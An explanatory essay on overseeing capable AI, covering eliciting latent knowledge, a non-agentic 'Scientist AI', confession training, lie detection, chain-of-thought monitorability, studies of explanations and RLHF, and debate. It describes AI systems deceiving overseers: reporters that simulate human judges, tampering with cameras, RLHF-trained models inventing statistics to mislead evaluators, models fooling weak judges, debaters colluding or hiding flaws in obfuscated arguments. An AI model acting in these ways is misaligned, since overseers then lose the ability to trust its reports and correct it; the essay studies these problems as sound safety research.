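| The vault stops the thief | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief openly takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A fake fools the person who labels the case | Safe (wrong) | Gone | Safe |
| The AI uses a trick that nobody could detect | None | Gone | Safe |

Suppose the developers train the reporter on 10,000 cases. If every label is right, the honest direct translator and the human simulator both score 10,000, so the score doesn't distinguish them. If fakes fool the labellers in 50 cases, the human simulator still scores 10,000 because it predicts their mistakes, but the direct translator scores 9,950, so the score favours the simulator.

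### A proof that good answers aren't enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Then a training method that doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training may produce one that predicts the evaluators' judgements rather than one that answers honestly. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, in a pattern a system could learn, then every system that performs as well as possible will predict their judgements.

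The first result shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely that is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and they may favour honest ones. Developers could also use information from inside the model, not just its answers. But the theorem means that even a perfect record on questions people can check wouldn't prove that a system is honest about the rest.

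Their definition of honesty also has a practical consequence. For a question about some fact Y, an answer y is honest if the system considers no other answer more probable, given what it has observed:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible answer ŷ.

Suppose a system thinks a plan has a 40 per cent chance of ending human control. If officials ask whether the plan will do so, the honest answer by this definition is no. They would need to ask for the probability to learn of the risk.

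### Better labels and simpler reporters

The most obvious remedy is to get better labels. A skilled operator could run the vault herself and try to fool the people watching. She knows what she did, so she can label a case correctly even if they can't. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, and she exploits one while the watchers are checking three others. A reporter that predicts what the watchers conclude will get this case wrong, and training will correct it.

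The reporter could instead learn to check all 100 weaknesses. It would answer as an unusually thorough person would, and be right about every trick the operator could invent. But it would still be wrong if the vault's AI exploited some fact about transistors that no human knows. Other AI systems could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues think finding explanations people can understand might take far more computing power than training a model that makes good predictions.

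Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. The direct translator only has to find where the model represents the diamond, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce how a person reasons about the whole scene. The translator therefore seems simpler, so the penalty should favour it.

The counterexample is a model that represents the vault as a huge number of atoms. A reporter would then need complicated rules to work out which atoms make up the diamond. These rules could become more complicated as the model gets larger and its concepts get further from ours, while a simulation of human reasoning stays the same size. At some point the honest reporter becomes more complicated than the human simulator, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

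Christiano and colleagues admit that the atoms example isn't particularly realistic. They reject a method if they can think of any plausible case where it fails, because they want one that will keep working on systems much more capable than today's. Their counterexamples show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice.

### When there is nothing to translate

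A diamond is a fairly easy case even for a model that represents only atoms. The positions of the atoms determine whether the diamond is on the pedestal, so a correct translation exists, although it may be long. Christiano and colleagues worry more about models whose internal workings don't correspond neatly to human concepts, which they call an ontology mismatch. For example, an AI might predict a society's future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

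Suppose officials ask such a system whether people will still be in control in 2040. The system may have nothing that corresponds to "control". It might instead represent how often parliaments pass laws, how often officials' orders have an effect, and how often people can shut down a machine they dislike. These have gone together in the past, so any of them would have been a reasonable translation of "control". But if the system predicts that in 2040 parliaments will pass more laws than ever and people will be unable to shut down any machines, the answer will depend on which translation it uses.

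Since the system has no belief about control, it's unclear what an honest answer would be. It could predict what the officials would say if they saw 2040, but this is what the human simulator does. Friedl and colleagues leave the problem out of their proofs by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that matches nothing in the system's model of the world.

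Christiano and colleagues limit their project to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The officials could likewise ask separate questions about laws, orders and off switches, but they would have to decide for themselves whether the answers mean they are in control.

### From 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ideas. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator gives different answers about two vaults that look the same on camera. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers at random. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a follow-up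 project that tries to tell, from inside the model, whether the diamond stays in the vault or someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to.

The problem was still open in 2026. In June, Friedl and colleagues offered no solution but hoped their work would lead others to propose one. In August, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposed varying the quality of oversight during training and making the model's answers depend on that quality. Once the model is in use, people would ask for the answer it would give to an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the model has to extrapolate from worse ones. It might give its own best answer or the answer that would satisfy a slightly cleverer human.

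### A predictor that doesn't want anything

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, hopes to make honesty easier by building a different kind of system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a Scientist AI. It would explain data and estimate probabilities but be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals to pursue in the world. Scientists could use it for research. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely each action they propose is to cause harm and blocking the dangerous ones.

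Current models learn partly by imitating people, who are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. A Scientist AI would instead learn from data that separate facts from claims. A statement is marked as fact if it comes from something like a direct measurement or a proof. If the owner of a bridge writes that it is safe, the data record only that he wrote this on a certain date. To explain why he wrote it, the system has to estimate whether the bridge is safe, and it can consider other explanations, such as his wanting to sell it. This is meant to address the human simulator problem by letting users ask about the bridge itself instead of what people would say about it.

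Developers also reward current models for answers that people like. A Scientist AI would never learn from the effects of its own answers. Its developers would score it only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, so training would not reward it for flattering users or making its predictions come true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training of this kind would be unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. To help bring about a major catastrophe, they argue, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. Very few possible predictors do this. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

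probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses the board game Go to illustrate how small R might be. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, someone playing at random would win with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The example also shows why C matters, because a program trained to win at Go easily finds good moves. Even if dangerous predictors are extremely rare, training could find one if it favoured them strongly enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that it wouldn't,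 because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, but they haven't proved that C is small.

In the talk, Bengio said the system would answer that a statement is true, false or unknown. It might answer "unknown" even when it knows the answer, but with enough data and computing power, people could trust it whenever it confidently answered "true" or "false". For future harm, they would ask whether the probability lies within a certain range. If the system isn't confident that an action is safe, they shouldn't take it.

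This would be a good rule for a guardrail, but if the system could be confident only about what human methods can settle, it would answer "unknown" about the most ambitious plans.

### Does "true" keep its meaning?

The main difficulty is that, where nobody has measured a bridge, nothing forces the system to use "the bridge is safe" in its ordinary sense. It might instead use the sentence to mean that a careful engineer would conclude that the bridge is safe. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both 2026 papers, so the two groups aren't rivals.

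Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many different reports, so a system looking for good explanations will tend to use facts instead of learning each speaker's habits. They also expect the distinction between facts and claims to carry over to new subjects, as language generally does. They present both points as assumptions that need testing. In his talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of words would drift, and suggested comparing the system's use of words with an ordinary language model's. That would reveal a large drift, but might miss a drift towards what people would say, because ordinary models learn from what people say.

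Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", since the system might have internal beliefs that it can't put into words. They don't think ELK needs to be fully resolved, because if the system were secretly steering people towards disaster, its answers would have to contain the coordinated errors that Bengio and colleagues argue are very rare.

This reply works better against a secret plan than against a human simulator. A human simulator has no plan, but it underestimates danger wherever people would, and its errors are correlated because people share blind spots. If guessing what people would conclude fits the data as well as finding the truth does, such predictors may not be rare. Separating facts from claims in the data is meant to prevent this, so a lot depends on how well the separation works. Bengio and colleagues list what this step must achieve but haven't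 yet supplied a complete method.

Other critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. One reader in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as lasting goals even if it had no hidden aims. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that such a system would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent.

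Even if everything worked, the system's knowledge would still be limited by its data. A perfect Scientist AI trained in 1930 could honestly have given a low probability that refrigerants would damage the ozone layer.

### Confessions

Some companies already train models to be more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report on its own answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and anything the model was unsure about. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower that reward.

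In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it hadn't followed the instruction.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 22 per cent of those. In most of the failures, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake, so more honesty wouldn't fix them.

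The trainers didn't need to know whether the model had followed its instructions. OpenAI suggests this is because a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to write than a false one that would convince the judge. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

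This is encouraging, because the confessions became more honest than the judge could enforce. But OpenAI needed a stronger evaluator to measure the improvement, so the claims could still be checked. If nobody can evaluate a plan, a false account of it might be as easy to defend as a true one. Also, confessions describe what a model has just done, while overseers need to know what a plan will do over many years. A model could be completely honest about its past actions and still give the answer people expect about the plan's effects.

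### Catching lies that researchers planted

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know when a model is lying, and the easiest way is to make it lie. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes two earlier experiments of this kind. Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, for instance whenever the name Bob appeared. They often found the right answer in the activity of the models' middle layers even when the output was wrong. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Anthropic's November 2025 comparison of honesty training and lie detection also used models whose lies the researchers could identify.

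These experiments show that a model can represent a truth it doesn't report, and that researchers can sometimes find it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites related evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that larger models do this better. But the experimenters knew the right answers in advance. A detector trained on such examples might be tracking what is true or what a well-informed person would believe. The two match in every example, so the detector's success doesn't show which it would track on a question nobody can answer. A model trained to lie about Bob may also represent its lies differently from one that learned on its own to deceive people.

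### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In OpenAI's example of the letter, the model wrote that it needed exact word counts, that these were hard to guarantee, and that it should approximate. A reader would have had good reason to check the numbers. OpenAI treats confessions and written reasoning as complementary. The reasoning can show how a model came to take a shortcut, and confessions still worked in early tests when the model wrote no reasoning.

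Written reasoning is useful to overseers only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and Anthropic's research suggests that it sometimes doesn't. It must also be monitorable, meaning that a reader can tell when the model is doing something it shouldn't. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, is less monitorable than that of earlier models. This is a reason not to assume that this kind of oversight will improve as models do, although one company's judgement of one model doesn't establish a trend.

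Reading a model's reasoning is probably most useful for detecting bad intentions, because an overseer can understand "they won't notice this" without understanding the plan. But the overseer would miss a mistake in physics that only the model has mastered, even if the model wrote the mistake out in full.

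## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

An honest AI can still make mistakes, and people might catch them by reading its explanations. Researchers have tested this many times on small problems by showing people an AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and having them decide whether to accept it. A useful explanation would lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but explanations have often led them to accept more of both.

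### Beer reviews and law school questions

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84 per cent on the reviews, 65 per cent on the LSAT). In earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate than its users, so explanations could raise users' scores just by making them agree with the AI more often.

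Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also highlighted phrases supporting its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall scores on the other tasks either. They tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT.

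On the book reviews, explanations helped people a little even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to trust it less. People also found out after every review whether they were right. The overseers of a new power grid would probably have neither advantage.

A human wrote the LSAT explanations, arguing for each wrong option as well as the right one. That part of the experiment therefore shows how people respond to an argument for a wrong answer, which isn't quite the same as an honest account of a mistake.

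### When checking is easy

People may ignore the content of an explanation because checking it takes as much work as solving the problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong answer. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80 per cent of the time. For some people, it also drew its path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

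In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. But when the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the drawing but was much harder to check.

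In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

So people can be careful when checking is easy and worth the effort. Officials approving a plan for a power grid have far more than 50 cents at stake, which gives them more reason to check carefully, but that wouldn't help if they couldn't follow the plan at all. The blue line also worked only because the researchers' software could detect the mistake, and software can't highlight a mistake that neither it nor its developers can detect.

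*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where explanations allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they had also done so without explanations. This fits the theory well, although Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes came from tasks such as mazes and trivia.

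They also suggest a harder maze problem, in which the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. If the AI draws only the shortest path to that exit, people can see that the path leads out, but not whether another exit is nearer. To check that, they would need the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, an AI that recommends an economic plan normally claims that the plan is better than the alternatives, so a complete and truthful description of that plan alone wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

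Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether people can use an explanation to check the AI's answer matters more than whether it reflects how the AI reached that answer. An AI could report its reasoning exactly and still leave people unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

### Do language models explain better?

Many older systems could only highlight words or list the factors that had influenced a prediction. Current language models write fluent explanations of almost anything, but this doesn't seem to have removed the problem. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could check reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

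In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to recreate the position of someone who can follow the subject but not solve the problem. They gave high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from other rates in the paper.

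| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help. The evidence for this is less clear than the researchers suggest. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 53 and 58 per cent is about five judgements and could easily be chance. People who saw the full reasoning also made as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides. Arguments on both sides still look like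 the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

More worryingly, nothing helped much. Even with the best explanations, people judged only 60 per cent of answers correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. When people also saw arguments against the answer, they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, again with LSAT questions. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5 per cent of the time if it was right and found the correct answer 27.5 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Explanations written by a language model raised these figures to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent, and people's overall score from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. The figures imply that the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, so people with explanations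 did better than they would have by always agreeing with it.

An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a good explanation can point to something the reader can check. Someone who doesn't know enough physics can't check a physics exam answer this way. But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no benefit from explanations, perhaps partly because theirs were at most two sentences long.

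In the more hopeful study, people also rated the language model's explanations highest for understanding and clarity, so their impression was accurate. But Fok and Weld cite studies where explanations made people more confident, or made the AI seem more useful, without necessarily improving their decisions. So an overseer's sense that they understand a plan is weak evidence that they would notice a mistake in it.

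### Training a model to win approval

Training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged the outputs of two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common form of such training.

Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage and the model's answer and argument. Another ten evaluators, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

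| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers like those people judged correct on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading | Answers like those people preferred from chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | Programs that passed two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

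Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. In the first reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators were making an effort, as they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on those written before it.

The reading models weren't honest. They invented statistics and picked out misleading quotations, and training made them better at it. Wen and colleagues also tried a lie detector on their own models. It did little better than guessing, though it had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write bad code.

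The programs are more relevant to honest systems, because a tangled program isn't a lie. After training, incorrect programs were more tangled and harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on simple tests, which the programs often passed even though they were wrong. Nobody had rewarded the model for being hard to understand, but training it on a few easily measured results made its work harder to follow, which left people even more dependent on those results.

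These models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have done better. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models misled people much less often. But developers can reward correctness only where they can check the answers.

Researchers have also tried to train models to be easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites work in which models learn to write clearer reasoning, which also helps human readers. It proposes a measure of whether a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving the justifications requires outside information suited to the subject. A better-written explanation may not help much if it gives readers nothing new to check it against.

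### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn ideas previously found only in a machine comes from chess. The program AlphaZero learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

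AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the sequences of moves it chose with others it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a pattern that was stronger in the chosen sequences. In one version of the method, they find the simplest vector *v* for which

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of numbers after *t* moves of the chosen sequence, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the list after *t* moves of a rejected one. Each such vector stands for a possible concept. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it contained something that seemed to be missing from human games and another AI could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions where the concept mattered.

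In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a pawn would chase it back to that square. The detour seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence around the opponent's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever and could explain much of the reason for it.

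The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores of four grandmasters who solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each tried only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Their combined score rose from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster got only one more right. The later puzzles may have been easier. All four received the lessons, so the scores don't show how much they would have improved through practice alone. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then failed to find its move in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

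Even so, it's impressive that people could learn anything from a few sequences of moves without explanation. An AI that could talk and answer questions might teach much more. But the researchers had already discarded concepts that another AI couldn't learn, so the study shows only that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows.

Several things made this teaching possible. The rules of chess don't change, so lessons stay useful, unlike lessons about the constantly changing factories in Christiano's 2021 story. The pupils were among the best players in the world and could recognise a good idea from a few examples. Many positions illustrated the same idea, and AlphaZero's results gave everyone good reason to think its moves were strong.

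Experts could also read a plan for an economy, but they would have far fewer of the other advantages. People change their behaviour in response to a new policy, and a government can't quickly test the policy in a dozen similar countries first. The plan also wouldn't come with a record of thousands of wins under the same rules.

The scoring would also be a problem. The test counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, but officials who took the same test on an AI's economic plans would get full marks for learning to agree with the AI, even when it was wrong.

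### When nobody has the answers

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers or had a very good substitute, which they needed to tell whether an explanation had helped. But in the stories about AI takeover, nobody can establish beforehand whether a plan is good.

Researchers can partly get around this by choosing people who can't solve a problem that others can, as Palod and colleagues did. But to apply their results to a superhuman plan, we would have to assume that experts would judge it the way high school graduates judge exam physics. Experts might be more cautious, or they might trust their own judgement too much on a subject that only looks familiar.

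Another difference is that when an AI gave a wrong answer in these experiments, there was usually a mistake to find, such as a path through a wall. An honest description of a harmful plan may contain no mistake. The officials who automated their power grid, for instance, could have checked every statement about the plan, found nothing wrong, and still not seen that they would come to depend on the system.

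Researchers could test this by giving people entirely accurate descriptions of real past policies, without naming the country, and asking them to predict the harm. The researchers could then check the predictions against what happened.

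## Can a plan be checked by people who do not understand it?

People often check things they could never have made. Someone who can't cook can still tell that the fish is burnt. If plans for a power grid or an economy could be checked this way, it would matter much less that explanations often fail to help people catch mistakes, because overseers could verify the few claims they cared about and ignore the rest. Researchers disagree sharply about how often this is possible.

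### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, including alignment research. He said the same in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. For example, football fans can see who is winning, and customers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one.

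His most useful evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Yet reviewing committees agree 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 per cent of the time on accepting the ones rated highest. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, so the 77 per cent figure is less impressive than it seems. Committees can also agree because they have missed the same mistake.

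Leike also lists exceptions. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours. Shoppers would need a laboratory to find out what is in a nutritional supplement, and he notes that poor products often flood markets where buyers can't easily check quality.

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic, at least about the plans that matter most to him. In MIRI's essay he considers "pivotal acts", actions big enough to stop anyone else's AI from destroying the world. He argues that if people can't already perform such an act, an AI that can must know something they don't. He concludes that people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the act would do, so no plan powerful enough to save the world can be made safe by having people check it.

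People can sometimes check an AI's answer even if they couldn't have found it themselves. If an AI works out the combination of a safe, for example, its users can check it by turning the dial. A plan to save the world is harder to check because it has many effects, some of them years away, and people can't try it first.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that experience in research and development shows that verifying work is much easier than generating it in virtually every domain. He also doubts that anyone needs a single world-saving act. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk, and people could check these one at a time.

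But engineers normally check a machine by running it, and overseers can't do that if they suspect that a program contains a trap. Leike thinks they might find it easier to rewrite the program than to find the trap, and he says it is an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. Christiano's own list of unsolved problems includes bad actions whose effects people could not recognise for many years. By then, he writes, the world may be too complex for people to judge whether the effects are good.

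### Easier, or easy enough?

Wentworth thinks the hopeful view comes from looking at the wrong problems. When computer scientists say that checking is easier than solving, they usually have in mind NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

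Christiano answered that he wouldn't need such a method. If someone gave him a program and he couldn't tell whether it would stop, he would send it back and ask for a clearer one. This is a good answer, and it applies to plans as well. Overseers only have to be able to check the plans they accept, as long as they are willing to reject the others and some useful plans remain.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says that if he thoroughly researched almost anything in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a flaw that customers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work with the same kind of flaws, because they won't know what to look for.

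One researcher objected that this shows only that checking is hard, and that noticing what is wrong with a fridge is still easier than building a better one. That is a fair defence of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, but it doesn't help overseers much. If designing a safe power grid would take a ministry 1,000 years and checking one would take 100, checking would be ten times easier, but the ministry still couldn't do it before the decision was due.

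Wentworth also describes a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their jobs properly. When it fails, one of them can't tell even with hindsight whether it was his fault, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. A government whose economy went wrong after it had adopted 10,000 linked changes might be in the same position.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

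Checking that a plan has no flaws is different from checking a particular flaw that someone has pointed out. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing one were death. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if they faced the same penalty for a mistake.

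Christiano added that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. A defender has to search everywhere for a hole that an attacker has hidden in one place. But if Alice says she has found the hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it exists by breaking in. Christiano had looked at some entries in a contest to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and he thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody showed it to them.

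Wentworth wasn't reassured, because people wouldn't know about any flaws they couldn't recognise even after someone had pointed them out. To see how the difficulty grows, Christiano suggested that researchers collect flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and check whether a slightly more capable AI could produce worse ones. This test is sensible for software, but it would be harder to run for plans that might end human control, because exploiting a flaw to prove it exists could itself be the disaster.

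### Debate

If confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, overseers could have a second AI system search for flaws. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about a later version of the idea, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a human fully understood.

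Suppose an AI called the proposer claims that hospitals will keep their power if the government disconnects the system that runs the grid. It supports this with ten smaller claims that together would show it is true. One is that the hospitals' generators will start by themselves. A second AI, the critic, disputes that claim, so the proposer breaks it into ten smaller ones, and the critic disputes one of those. Eventually they reach a claim like "this generator starts when the network cable is out", which the judge tests by sending a technician to pull out the cable.

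If each claim splits into ten simpler ones and the argument has ten levels, it ends in 10 billion simple statements. One person checking one statement a minute would need about 19,000 years to get through them all. In a debate, the judge follows only one path through the argument, reading ten sets of ten claims and then checking the last claim. At the same speed, the reading takes less than two hours. Nobody has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version simple enough for people to judge can be too long even for an AI to write out, although the AI's own version is short.

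This works because a false claim has to rest on at least one false claim at the next level, provided the judge checks that each set of ten, if true, would support the claim above it. A critic who knows where the mistake is can trace it down through the levels. If the original claim is true and the proposer supports it properly, there is nothing false to find, however clever the critic is. The judge still doesn't understand the grid, but if the critic is as capable as the proposer and trying hard to win, its failure to find a mistake is some evidence that there isn't one.

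The two systems might cooperate against the judge. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to do this, for instance by agreeing that the critic will ignore a dangerous design in return for a share of the gains. Christiano answers that developers needn't rely on the systems' incentives, because training could select for critics that raise convincing objections. If both systems were honest, the risk would be much smaller, because a critic that failed to mention a flaw couldn't deny knowing of it if the judge asked.

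### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A critic can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and fixed several problems with the rules. But a dishonest debater could still often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they had no fix for it.

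In the usual example, the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is in fact two large primes multiplied together. The proposer divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. The critic can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so it knows that at least one of the ten statements is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them might take longer than the age of the universe, so the critic has to guess which range to dispute.

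A critic that picked at random would have a one in 10 billion chance of reaching a single false statement at the bottom of a ten-level argument, and even a much better critic would often fail.

| Chance of picking the right branch at each level | Chance of finding the flaw after ten levels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00000001% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The judge then can't tell whether the critic failed to find a flaw or the argument has none. If the judge accepts every argument that survives, some of them will be false, but rejecting any argument too complicated for the critic to search properly will also exclude some true ones.

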